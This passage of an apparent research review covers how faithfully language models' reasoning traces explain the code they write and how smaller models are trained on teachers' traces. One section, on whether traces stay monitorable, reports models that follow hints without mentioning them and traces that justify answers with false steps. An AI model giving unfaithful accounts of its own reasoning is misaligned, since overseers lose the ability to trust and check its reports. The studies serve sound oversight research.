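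Readers need expertise to check a rationale against code. Two people who labelled the 14B model's analyses agreed moderately well (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the jury's agreement with either of them was about 0.15.

### Answers that form before the first word

A model can also work out an answer about code without writing any reasoning. Chen, Guo and colleagues (*From Brewing into Resolution*, 2026) studied how this happens inside the network. They gave 16 models short Python programs whose output was a single digit and asked for the output directly.

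At each layer, the researchers took the activations at the last token of the prompt and used a probe to test whether the right digit could be recovered from them. They also copied the activations into a second prompt that contained the question but not the program, and let the model's remaining layers finish the computation. If the model then produced the right digit, the activations already contained the answer in a form the model could use.

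In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the answer became recoverable an average of 10.7 layers before it became usable, a gap of about 38% of the network's depth. Across the 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42%. The model formed a usable answer and then gave a wrong one in 25.4% of cases when a program had two arithmetic steps, and in 47.5% when it had four. Restoring the earlier activations at a later layer corrected an average of 47.8% of these errors across the types of program tested.

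Chen and colleagues did not ask for rationales, but their results suggest two problems with any explanation the model might write afterwards. First, the digit formed in the model's layers before any explanation would begin, so the written steps could not have produced it. The steps could still match the internal computation, but nothing in the process guarantees that. Second, the explanation could leave out what decided the result. Chen and colleagues compared programs that used a loop with programs that had the same calculations written out line by line. The answer became recoverable at about the same depth in both, but became usable less often without the loop. An explanation that followed the arithmetic would read much the same for both programs and would not show this difference.

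A model can struggle to give even an accurate account of what a program does. *ReMind* (2025) tested five models on reasoning through the execution of working programs they had written. None of the models traced all of its programs correctly, and GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 55.3% of those from HumanEval.

It is less clear whether a model can form a whole program internally, as it can a digit. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe can predict from the hidden states at the end of the prompt whether the model's code will be correct. But the probe may mostly detect how hard the task is for the model, which doesn't require the model to have chosen a program. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports that on HumanEval, 85–88% of the tokens in a trace came after the model had committed to its solution, compared with 52–75%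 on a mathematics benchmark. The study attributes much of this later text to implementation details, which are often where programming errors occur.

Finding an answer early in a model's activations also doesn't mean that the model would already give that answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that, in arithmetic, the model's preferred answer usually became stably correct only near the end of the trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), which did not test code, similarly found that models almost never gave the right answer when stopped early, and that accuracy rose as the reasoning continued. But when a completed rationale stated a wrong answer, models usually repeated it, whatever the preceding steps implied. A finished draft of a program inside a trace might have the same effect.

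### Does a hard program force an honest trace?

The evidence so far mostly concerns tasks that a model can do without a trace, or shortcuts that need little thought. Perhaps harder tasks leave less room for unfaithful reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made a general version of this argument in 2025, which Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested on more models. Applied to programming, it runs as follows:

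1. The model cannot write a correct program for this task without a trace.
2. It can with one, so some of the necessary computation takes place through the trace.
3. Computation that takes place through the trace appears in its words.
4. The trace therefore shows how the model arrived at the program.

A transformer's fixed number of layers strengthens this argument, because a chain of dependent steps too long for those layers has to pass through written text. Chen and colleagues found that, without written reasoning, the share of programs for which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B formed a usable answer and kept it fell from 61.1% to 2.5% when the number of nested function calls rose from one to three.

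The first premise is harder to establish for programs than for single digits, because a model without a trace can still work in stages within the program itself, by naming intermediate values, writing helper functions and adding comments. Qwen3-32B gained 25 to 30 points from its trace on contest problems, which suggests that it needed the trace for some of them, but it solved many others without one.

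Dhoot and colleagues' evidence comes from science questions, which they gave to 11 models with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Simple hints stated the answer in the prompt, and complex hints required a calculation to find it. Models often followed the simple hints without mentioning them. For most models, unacknowledged use of the complex hints fell close to the level expected by chance. This is the result expected if the argument is right, although the models may have been less likely to follow a hint once they had to work it out in words.

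Whether a trace was necessary also depended on the model. Most models needed one to decode hints that involved multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points from having one. The models usually disclosed their use of a hint even when they could have decoded it without a trace, so the need for a trace doesn't explain all the disclosure the researchers saw.

The third premise is the weakest, because a trace can help with a computation without describing it correctly. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) showed this with small models trained on artificial school mathematics problems, where software could check every step of a trace against the quantities the problem required. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. Just over half of these invalid traces contained no error in form or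 arithmetic but used quantities the problem did not require.

The researchers also trained models on traces whose opening sentences they had scrambled into a random string of tokens. The models learned to write scrambled openings too, so none of their traces was a valid solution. These are the results for problems with 15 operations:

| Traces used in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Intact | 98.8% |
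| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% |
| No traces | 24.7% |

With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the models solved three times as many problems as they did without a trace. They evidently needed the trace, even though its scrambled opening made no sense as an explanation. The intact sentences at the end may account for much of the improvement. In some cases, a step used the wrong quantity but reached the right number because the two quantities happened to be equal. An invalid trace can still be a faithful record of what a model did, so Puduppully and colleagues make no claim about faithfulness. Their results show that a trace can be useful without being a correct explanation.

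When writing code, a model might need its trace to try three algorithms on small inputs and find one that works, but then justify the choice with a false proof. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method for predicting what programs return that rewards only the format and the final answer. A model that loses track of the variables in its trace and then guesses the right value earns the same reward as one that follows every step.

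The argument from necessity therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a model must write down intermediate results, in the trace or in the program itself, when the program depends on a long chain of steps that the model cannot carry out internally. Those results may be hard to read, and the explanation around them may be false. The argument also doesn't apply to lookup tables, because copying the expected values from the prompt takes almost no computation.

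## How smaller models are trained on rationales

Developers can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's rationales whether or not those rationales are faithful, or even correct. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect programming tasks, preferably with tests, and remove any that also appear in the benchmarks.
2. Have the teacher write a rationale and a program for each task, often several times.
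3. Discard outputs that fail a filter, such as programs that do not pass their tests.
4. Fine-tune the student on the rest, so that it learns to produce the rationale and the program from the task alone.

### What the student learns to predict

During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token of the teacher's text from the task and the teacher's tokens so far. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more probable. For a task *x*, a rationale *r* and a program *c*, it minimises this quantity, called the loss:

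$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log p(r_i \mid x, r_{<i}) \; - \; \sum_{j} \log p(c_j \mid x, r, c_{<j})$$

Suppose the teacher's repair of the list function continues with `set`. That token adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.2, but only 0.22 if the probability is 0.8.

Every token has the same weight in the loss. If a reasoning trace has 5,000 tokens and the program has 100, about 98% of the loss terms come from the trace. The loss also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound or the program works, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes too.

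Some developers instead treat the rationale and the program as separate exercises, with a weight *λ* between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\lambda)\sum_{j} \log p(c_j \mid x, c_{<j}) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{i} \log p(r_i \mid x, r_{<i})$$

The student learns to write the rationale and the program as separate tasks, with a marker in the input indicating which to write. After training, it can write the program without a rationale, so any benefit to its code must then come from how learning to write rationales changed its weights.

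The loss treats good and bad outputs the same way, so what the student learns depends heavily on the filter. Tests are the obvious filter for code, but they check only the code *c*, not the rationale. If a working repair came with a false explanation, it would pass the tests and the student would train on the explanation too. A language model can also judge the rationales, but it makes mistakes.

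### Early students and short rationales

The separate losses come from *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023), which covered language and mathematics tasks but not programming. The teacher was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and the students were smaller T5 models. On ANLI, a test of whether one text follows from another, a student with 770 million parameters outperformed PaLM prompted with worked examples, using only 80% of the available training data.

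Hsieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of loss. A student with 220 million parameters scored 43.6% on ANLI when it trained on answers alone, 43.5% when it learned to write a rationale followed by the answer, and 49.6% when it trained with separate losses for the rationale and the answer. A student that small may write poor rationales and then be misled by them, a problem that separate losses avoid.

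Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Code Generation Performance of Smaller Models by Distilling the Reasoning Ability*, applied separate losses to code. In their system, CodePLAN, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a plan for each training problem by working backwards from the reference solution. The main student was CodeT5, with 770 million parameters, and *λ* was 0.5. They report that CodePLAN raised pass@1 on APPS by over 130%. Their detailed results show where the gain came from:

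| How CodeT5 trained and wrote its code | Pass@1 on APPS |
|---|---|
| Trained on code alone | 1.10% |
| Trained to write a plan followed by code | 1.15% |
| Separate losses, coding without a plan | 1.30% |
| Separate losses, coding from one plan | 0.84% |
| Separate losses, coding from the best of 20 plans | 2.62% |

To pick the best plan, the system wrote up to ten programs for each of the 20 plans, or up to 200 per problem, and ran them on the example tests in the task description. Training on plans added only 0.2 percentage points, and the rest of the improvement came from this search. The student did worse with a single plan of its own than with no plan, so it had not learned to plan reliably.

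Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought in Neural Code Generation*, used separate small models for planning and coding. Their model, COTTON, only writes rationales, which other models receive in their prompts. They created it by fine-tuning CodeLlama-7B on 9,000 rationales written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Fine-tuning took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. GPT-3.5-Turbo also filtered the rationales by judging whether each one matched the reference code, without using tests.

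The table shows how CodeT5+, a code model with six billion parameters, performed with rationales from different models. OpenEval is a set of 178 problems that the researchers assembled from contest material.

| Writer of the rationale | HumanEval | OpenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 20.2% |
| CodeT5+ itself | 32.3% | 21.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B before training | 38.4% | 28.1% |
| COTTON | 42.7% | 35.4% |
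| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.6% | 36.5% |

CodeLlama's rationales raised the HumanEval score by 12.2 points before any training, and COTTON's raised it by 16.5, so training added 4.3 points. On OpenEval, training accounted for about half of the gain. The student therefore learned something useful from its teacher, but the total gains overstate how much.

Yang and colleagues define the scores with rationales as the result of a second attempt after a failure, which would exaggerate the benefit of rationales. However, a few scores fall when a rationale is added, which could not happen if tasks solved on the first attempt still counted as solved. Either way, the same rule applied to every rationale writer, so the comparison between writers is fair.

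### Students of reasoning models

DeepSeek trained smaller models on long reasoning traces from R1 instead of short plans, but did not release the training samples. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) presents an open collection of R1 reasoning traces for code, built at NVIDIA.

They gathered 28,904 contest problems and had R1 solve each one many times, for a total of 736,712 Python solutions with traces. They checked that each response had a trace and a program with valid syntax. They also removed the few responses whose traces contained marked blocks of code, so the students probably learned mostly from reasoning in prose. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, without reinforcement learning. These are the results on 279 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025:

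| Size of student | DeepSeek's students | NVIDIA's students |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| 14 billion | 51.3% | 59.4% |
| 32 billion | 58.1% | 61.8% |

R1 itself scored 65.6%. NVIDIA's students specialised in contest code, which gave them an advantage over DeepSeek's more general models. The gap between student and teacher was wider on hard problems. NVIDIA's smallest student solved 95.4% of the easy problems, compared with 98.5% for R1, but only 18.0% of the hard ones, compared with 37.4% for R1. None of these students trained on R1's programs without the reasoning traces, so the results do not separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the code.

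The largest student also learned to write longer traces for harder problems, as R1 does, and used a similar number of tokens. QwQ-32B used many more tokens and scored slightly lower.

Surprisingly, filtering by tests made the students worse. Ahmad and colleagues took 445,618 samples for which tests were available and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter student on different parts of them:

| Training data | Samples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
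|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Programs that passed | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Programs that failed | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

The full set is about three times as large as the others, which may explain its advantage. But the last two sets are the same size, and the student did better with the failed programs. The researchers found that the failed programs came from harder problems. Keeping only working programs removes much of the difficult material, since the teacher fails on it most often. The researchers would have had to compare solutions to the same problems to find out whether a correct solution makes a better example than a wrong one.

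Ahmad and colleagues favoured variety over correctness, so they kept the failed programs in the dataset. Scores were still rising at 736,712 samples, and the largest gains came from adding new, varied and difficult problems.

### Rationales anchored in execution

A rationale about code often contains claims that a computer can check, such as the value of a variable after a certain line. Several groups have built training rationales around values recorded while a program runs.

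Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024), in *NExT*, used such records for program repair. Their software runs the faulty program on a test and adds the values to the code as comments. Each comment shows only what changed on that line, with a number for its place in the order of execution. In long loops, the software leaves out the middle rounds. For the first draft of the list function, spread over two lines, the record might look like this:

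```python
def second_largest(xs):    # (0) xs=[5, 5, 3]
    values = sorted(xs)    # (1) values=[3, 5, 5]
    return values[-2]      # (2) __return__=5
```

A rationale based on this record might read:

> At step 1, values is [3, 5, 5], so values[-2] is 5, another copy of the largest number. The expected output is 3. If values were [3, 5], values[-2] would be 3. The function should remove duplicates before sorting, and return None if fewer than two values remain.

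Software could check the first sentence against the record, but it couldn't check the proposed repair this way because the record covers only the faulty program.

NExT trains a model on its own rationales, so it needs no larger teacher. Google's PaLM 2-L wrote 32 rationales and repairs for each problem that it had rarely solved before. NExT kept those whose code passed the tests, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. On 1,468 faulty programs based on MBPP, pass@1 rose from 23.2% to 49.3%. It reached 40.8% even when the trained model received the new bugs without execution records.

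The filter did not check the quality of the rationales, but they still improved with training. Before training, only about 30% of PaLM's rationales explained the bug correctly, and some mentioned errors that did not appear in the record. Human raters compared rationales for 104 repairs from GPT-3.5 and from PaLM before and after training. They chose PaLM's pre-training-run rationale as the best in 6.7% of cases and its later rationale in 32.7%. Rationales from the trained model also helped smaller models repair more programs.

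It is less clear that the rationales improved the repairs. Ni and colleagues trained other versions of the model without rationales, without execution records, or with neither, and tested them on 164 faulty HumanEval programs. Before training, PaLM repaired 32.2% of the programs with execution records and 30.3% without them.

| | Trained to write rationales | Trained to write only the repair |
|---|---|---|
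| With execution records | 42.5% | 44.5% |
| Without execution records | 38.1% | 31.4% |

Rationales helped by 6.7 points when the model had no record, but not when it had one. The record may supply information that the model would otherwise have to work out in words. On the MBPP bugs, rationales also increased the share of problems that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. The study's abstract reports a gain of 14.3 points on the HumanEval programs, but the difference in its table is 10.3.

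SemCoder (2024) and CODEI/O (2025) instead train a student to work out the values itself. A teacher reasons from a program and an input to the output, and also from a program and an output to an input that would produce it. Running the program shows whether the final answer is right, and the student trains on the reasoning that led to right answers. For the repaired list function and `[5, 5, 3]`, the reasoning has to end in 3, though its steps may still contain mistakes.

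MIMIC, which Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Imitation Game*, checks the steps more closely and removes the code from the student's view. The researchers observed that models often recognise contest problems and recall a memorised solution instead of reasoning. MIMIC therefore converts the problems in four stages:

1. Software classifies a contest problem that has an accepted solution and reduces it to its mathematical core.
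2. A language model rewrites that core as an everyday question, using material from educational texts.
3. The system analyses the branches and loops in the solution, chooses inputs that exercise different paths, and works them into the question.
4. It adds logging statements to the solution, runs it, and has a language model write a rationale that follows the logged values.

The list function could become a question about a competition with scores of 5, 5 and 3, asking for the second-highest distinct score. If the log contained the distinct values 3 and 5, followed by the answer 3, the rationale might be:

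> Two competitors share the top score of 5, so there are only two distinct scores, 3 and 5. The second-highest is 3.

The numbers come from the log, so the language model only has to explain how they are connected. Reinforcement learning can also use the logged values to reward the student for correct intermediate steps.

### Carrying the skill to other tasks

In *CODEREASONER* (2025), Tang, Ye and colleagues criticised the data behind SemCoder and CODEI/O. They first examined 50 wrong predictions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 47, the model correctly identified the program's purpose but made mistakes in tracing its execution. For example, one program would change the text "biec" only if it contained the letter *a*. The model described this rule correctly, but then stated that "biec" contained an *a*.

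Tang and colleagues argued that the earlier training data gave models too little practice at this kind of tracking. The teacher models had produced programs that looked like real software, with many classes and helper functions, but had very simple logic. One example defined a class for managing variables just to test basic operations on dictionaries and lists. Tang and colleagues also argued that student models that only imitate a teacher's reasoning struggle with new types of question.

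Their own method, CodeReasoner, uses short programs built around Python's standard operations, with nested loops and conditions. QwQ-32B wrote the reasoning for about 17,000 of them. After fine-tuning on this reasoning, the student went through reinforcement learning on nearly 19,000 programs, with a reward only for correct answers. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct were:

| Task | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
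|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output (CRUXEval) | 61.0% | 75.1% | 85.6% |
| Predict the input (CRUXEval) | 66.0% | 45.6% | 86.3% |
| Will a given line run? | 78.6% | 85.1% | 86.4% |
| What type and value does a variable have after a line? | 51.7% | 63.7% | 67.2% |
| Which line runs next? | 49.7% | 47.3% | 51.4% |

Imitation alone made the student worse at predicting inputs. It had learned to reconsider as its teacher did, but not when to stop, and some of its reasoning repeated itself. About 35% of its answers exceeded the length limit at the start of reinforcement learning, but only 5% did by the end. Across eight measures, the average rose only slightly with either method alone, from 59.0% to 61.0% with imitation and to 60.0% with reinforcement learning, but it reached 77.1% with both.

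The last three questions in the table were not part of the training, so they show how well the skill transferred. The student got better at tracking variables but barely improved at predicting which line would run next. CODEI/O scored 70.9%, 48.5% and 40.9% on the three questions, lower than Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct before its training. SemCoder scored 46.7% on the first and gave no usable answers to the other two, but it had started from a different model.

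Success also depended on the student model. When Tang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B in the same way, its accuracy on variables fell from 38.8% to 12.9%, even though its average over all the tasks improved. The trained Qwen student still depended on written reasoning. When it answered directly, its average dropped to 48.9%, below the untrained model's 59.0% with reasoning.

All of these tasks concern what existing code does. In *Teaching LLM to Reason*, Bao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training also helps a model write code. They argued that models should not imitate the execution of code at all, because efficient programs often use elaborate methods designed for large inputs, and following those steps on a few numbers wastes effort. In one of their examples, following the program's steps took 695 tokens, compared with 236 when the model chose its own approach.

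In their method, TeaR, the model reads a programming problem and an input but no code, and has to work out the answer in words. There is no teacher, only a reward for the right answer. The training set contained 200,000 examples based on about 2,400 problems. These were the effects on writing code:

| Starting model | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench (writing code) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% → 72.6% | 28.5% → 36.8% |
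| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 65.2% → 82.3% | 37.0% → 35.0% |

Both models were base models, so part of their large gains on HumanEval may come from learning to give a complete answer. Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions of the two models scored 80.5% and 84.8%, both higher than the TeaR versions. On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, one model improved and the other became slightly worse. But TeaR raised the LiveCodeBench score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student from 39.5% to 44.3%, so a model already trained on long traces can still benefit from this practice.

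Fine-tuning on MIMIC's rationales raised the average score on three code benchmarks by less than one point for each of three student models, while general reasoning improved by 1.5 to 3.6 points. With reinforcement learning, the gains on code were 2.4 to 4.0 points. These figures need some caution, because the scoring may have missed many correct answers, perhaps due to their format. Qwen3-8B scored only 22.6% on HumanEval before training, while an older model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 64.6% in Ghoshal and colleagues' experiments.

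There is better evidence that students carry skills between programming languages. Ahmad and colleagues also had R1 write 355,792 solutions in C++, and trained students on the Python collection, the C++ collection or both. They tested them on LiveCodeBench, which uses Python, and on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which require C++. The results for the 32-billion-parameter student were:

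| Language of the training samples | LiveCodeBench | IOI points |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 61.7% | 145.5 |
| C++ | 60.6% | 168.5 |
| Both | 61.5% | 175.5 |

The student trained only on C++ did almost as well on Python problems as the one trained on Python, despite training on half as many samples. The comparison omits the untrained model's score, but another student of the same size, Bespoke-Stratos-32B, scored only 30.1% after training on a much smaller collection. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have carried over from C++ to Python, perhaps because the traces lay out an algorithm before the choice of language matters. The gap was larger for the 14-billion-parameter student, which scored 54.2% on LiveCodeBench after training on C++ and 59.4% after training on Python. Both languages are common in training data, and the same traces might help much less in low-resource languages,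 where Wong and colleagues found that good advice often led to faulty code.

### Advice without training

A teacher can also turn reasoning traces into general advice and put it in the student's prompt, without changing the student's weights. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2026) describes this method. The student attempts each task twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. The teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, examines the cases in which only one attempt succeeded and explains how reasoning helped or hurt. The larger GPT-5.4 uses these explanations to write three candidate prompts, and the researchers keep the one that works best on separate tasks.

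For example, if the student had solved the list function only with reasoning, the teacher might suggest checking inputs with repeated values. One of the study's real prompts, for predicting errors in Python programs, includes advice to check the types of the actual values and report the first operation that fails. Such advice added an average of only 56 tokens to a prompt.

Faisal and colleagues tested four students, two Qwen3 and two Gemma 4 models, on writing programs and on predicting inputs, outputs and errors. With reasoning off, the advice raised accuracy in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and by an average of 3.5 points across all 16. The gains were largest in predicting errors, where Qwen3-4B rose from 44.7% to 56.2%. When the teacher wrote the advice without seeing the traces, accuracy was 2.9 points lower on average. The traces therefore contained information that the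 answers alone did not, although the difference was statistically significant in only five of the 16 combinations.

Replacing full reasoning with the advice cut output tokens by 56.3% on average. Accuracy fell by only 1.3 points for the Gemma models, but by 16.8 points for the Qwen models. When the researchers limited reasoning to a similar number of tokens, the models were more accurate with the advice in five of the six combinations tested.

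Much of the advice was specific to the student. A prompt based on a model's own attempts added 3.5 points, while one based on another model's attempts added 1.3. Advice based on another model's attempts helped with predicting errors and writing programs, but slightly lowered the average score for predicting inputs and outputs.

Borrowed advice corrected 47.3% of the failures that only the receiving model had made, but 21.3% of those that both models shared. Tasks that both models failed are probably harder. The students also answered each task only once, with some randomness, so some of the corrections on easier tasks would probably have happened without any advice.

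## What a student takes from a teacher's reasoning

A student trained on a teacher's rationales may write better programs without having learned to reason as the teacher does. The training text contains the steps of a solution, a particular way of working through them, and a lot of code, and the student could improve by learning any of these.

In the reasoning trace for the list function, the model sorted the list, tried `[5, 5, 3]`, noticed that the repeated value gave the wrong answer, and then tried a list with one item. A student that trains on many traces like this one might learn:

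- *The steps.* Repeated values distort a ranking, so a program should remove them before it sorts. The student could apply this to other functions that rank things.
- *The form and habits.* The student tries its draft on an awkward input, doubts the result and goes back. These habits could help with any function, even if the numbers in the training traces were wrong.
- *Knowledge of code.* In Python, `set` removes duplicates and `values[-2]` fails on a list with one item. The student could have learned this from the programs alone.

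A student that reasons better after distillation may owe some of the improvement to the programs in its training data, an explanation that is easy to overlook. Training on code can improve a model's reasoning in general, though it is unclear which aspects of code are responsible (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*).

Researchers can test these explanations by changing the training traces and leaving the final answers alone. The explanations predict roughly the following effects:

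| Change to the traces | If students learn steps | If students learn habits | If students learn about code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the details wrong | Much worse | Little change | Little change |
| Shuffle the steps | Worse | Worse | Little change |
| Keep the content but remove the hesitation and backtracking | Little change | Worse | Little change |
| Move the rationale after the code | Worse | Worse | Little change |

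### Code first, explanation afterwards

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, tested the last of these changes. They built a dataset that keeps the rationale separate from the code, so they could train models on either order. Models trained to write the code first and explain it afterwards did 9.86% better, in relative terms, than models trained in the usual order of reasoning first. For a model that solves 50% of tasks, that would mean solving about 55%. They also report that training with the reasoning first did not significantly improve the code.

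An explanation that follows the code cannot guide it. With the code *c* first, the loss for a task *x* and a rationale *r* becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j} \log p(c_j \mid x, c_{<j}) \; - \; \sum_{i} \log p(r_i \mid x, c, r_{<i})$$

The rationale does not appear in the first sum, so a user could stop the trained model at the end of the program and get exactly the same program. The rationale can therefore help only by changing the model's weights during training. To predict the sentence "the set keeps only one 5", the student has to compute what `set(xs)` does to the list, and it uses the same weights to write its next program. The separate losses in CodePLAN and in Hsieh and colleagues' work rely on the same effect.

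Writing the code before the rationale may also help by keeping a poor rationale from misleading the student. In the usual order, the student learns to write code that follows the teacher's rationale, but after training it has to follow its own, which may be worse. CodePLAN's student solved fewer problems with a single plan of its own than with no plan. Comparing both orders with training on code alone would show how much of the 9.86% improvement comes from learning more and how much from being misled less.

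The result probably doesn't extend to long reasoning traces. A trace in which the model tries several drafts is useful because it comes before the answer. The student in the CodeReasoner study, which learned to predict what programs do, lost all of its gain when it had to answer directly. Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model also still wrote explanations as it worked. An explanation may be most useful as training material when the student can already write a short function directly, but the student needs to reason before answering a contest problem that takes some searching.

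### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that students learn the form of a teacher's reasoning rather than its content, in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 of R1's traces for mathematics and programming, and its LiveCodeBench score rose from 48.9% to 57.0%. They obtained almost the same improvement with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Earlier research had found LoRA poor at teaching new knowledge, so they argue that the student was mainly learning patterns of reasoning. This suggests that new knowledge of code was not the main reason for the improvement, at least for a 32-billion-parameter model that already knew Python well. A small student working in Perl might have much more to learn about the language.

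The team then damaged the traces in various ways, but only for mathematics. They used 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model, and tested the students on four benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 56.7% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Traces that reached a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
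| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

Li, Cao and colleagues concluded that the structure of a reasoning trace matters, while the content of individual steps has little effect. Students trained on shuffled traces copied the teacher's habits without learning when they were useful. More than 92% of their responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on traces with 67% of the steps deleted also used many more of these words than the untrained model, but were less accurate.

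Wrong content in the traces removed much of their benefit, although the losses look small next to the total score. Undamaged traces added 9.6 points, while traces with wrong answers added 6.4, a third less. Replacing 70% of the digits removed almost half of the benefit, and shuffling a third of the steps did about as much harm. The smaller differences may be chance, because a single question on AIME 2024, one of the four benchmarks, moves the average by 0.8 points.

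Random digits are also a mild form of wrong content. If 70% of digits are random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the rest), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A student that learned these frequencies perfectly would still give the right digit the highest probability. This signal disappears only when every digit is random, which is when the score collapsed. The experiment shows that students can learn from noisy content, but it doesn't show that they ignore content.

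Shuffling the steps changes a trace's meaning as well as its form. For example, "Sort what is left" makes sense after "Remove repeated values" but not before it. Students that learn steps should also do badly on shuffled traces, because each step relies on the results of earlier ones.

The version of the paper published in November 2025 is more cautious. It drops the phrase "structure, not content, is what matters!" from the title. Li, Cao and colleagues now say traces with wrong content still produce significant gains, while disordered traces produce smaller gains or make the student worse. In *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue more strongly that imitating format outweighs real understanding when models learn mathematics by fine-tuning.

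The original paper also has evidence that students partly learn to make better use of abilities they already have. On olympiad mathematics, fine-tuning improved results about as much as giving the student without fine-tuning 2 to 16 attempts and counting a problem as solved if any was right. Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 10% of these problems even with eight attempts, and gained little from fine-tuning. If the same is true of programming, a teacher's traces will help most with problems the student can already solve occasionally.

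In the closest comparison in code, Ahmad and colleagues found that a student learned more from R1's failed programs, which came from harder problems, than from an equal number of working ones. A student can evidently learn a lot from traces that end in an incorrect program.

### Traces that belong to another problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models on traces that had nothing to do with the task, which was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. They recorded every square the algorithm considered, with its coordinates and costs, so software could check every line. The researchers trained the student models, which had half a billion parameters, from scratch.

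In one version of the training data, the researchers paired each maze and its correct path with the trace for a different maze. Students trained on these swapped traces found about as many correct paths as students trained on the correct traces, and did better on unfamiliar types of maze. Training on correct traces did work better than training on paths alone. But if irrelevant traces help about as much, the benefit can't come from the steps in them. The students may have learned to use the extra tokens for computation, regardless of their content.

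This seems to contradict the experiment in which Li, Cao and colleagues replaced all the steps in a trace with steps from other problems and the student ended up worse than before training. The most likely reason is that their student had already learned English and mathematics from a vast amount of text in which later sentences depend on earlier ones, so irrelevant steps could mislead it. A model trained from scratch on mazes has had no such training and can learn to treat the trace as filler. Students for code are almost always pretrained models, so the mathematics result is probably the better guide.

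Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, used pretrained models with one to two billion parameters to answer questions about short texts. Each training trace classified the question and then quoted the facts needed to answer it. For comparison, they made traces with the wrong classification and the wrong facts, followed by the right answer. Training on the wrong traces did not consistently make the student models less accurate.

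One question was where else a man worked while he was employed at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct answer was the History Museum of Armenia. After training on wrong traces, Llama-3.2-1B cited his 1959 job at an air force college but then gave the right answer.

These students hardly needed a trace, since training on answers alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 6.35% to 60.33% on the dataset with that question. If a model can find the answer directly in the text, a wrong trace does little damage. Models are less able to do this when a problem needs a longer calculation, as Puduppully and colleagues found when they scrambled the first 30% of the sentences in traces for school mathematics problems. Contest programming is probably more like those problems than like looking up a fact, but none of these studies swapped or falsified traces for code.

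A student's accuracy also doesn't show whether its traces are valid. In the maze experiments, students trained on swapped traces consistently wrote invalid ones. Students trained on correct traces wrote many valid traces, but sometimes wrote invalid ones even when they found the right path. Training on correct traces therefore doesn't guarantee that a student will write correct ones, but without it the student's traces are likely to be useless to a reader.

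When Valmeekam and colleagues trained students further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths, accuracy rose but the validity of the traces did not consistently improve. In some cases, students that had started with correct traces wrote fewer valid ones afterwards.

### Traces in a familiar style

If students are sensitive to how a trace is written, a teacher's own trace may not be the best one to learn from. Wang (2026) tested this on code in *TraceForge*, training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 examples from the work of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a coding agent.

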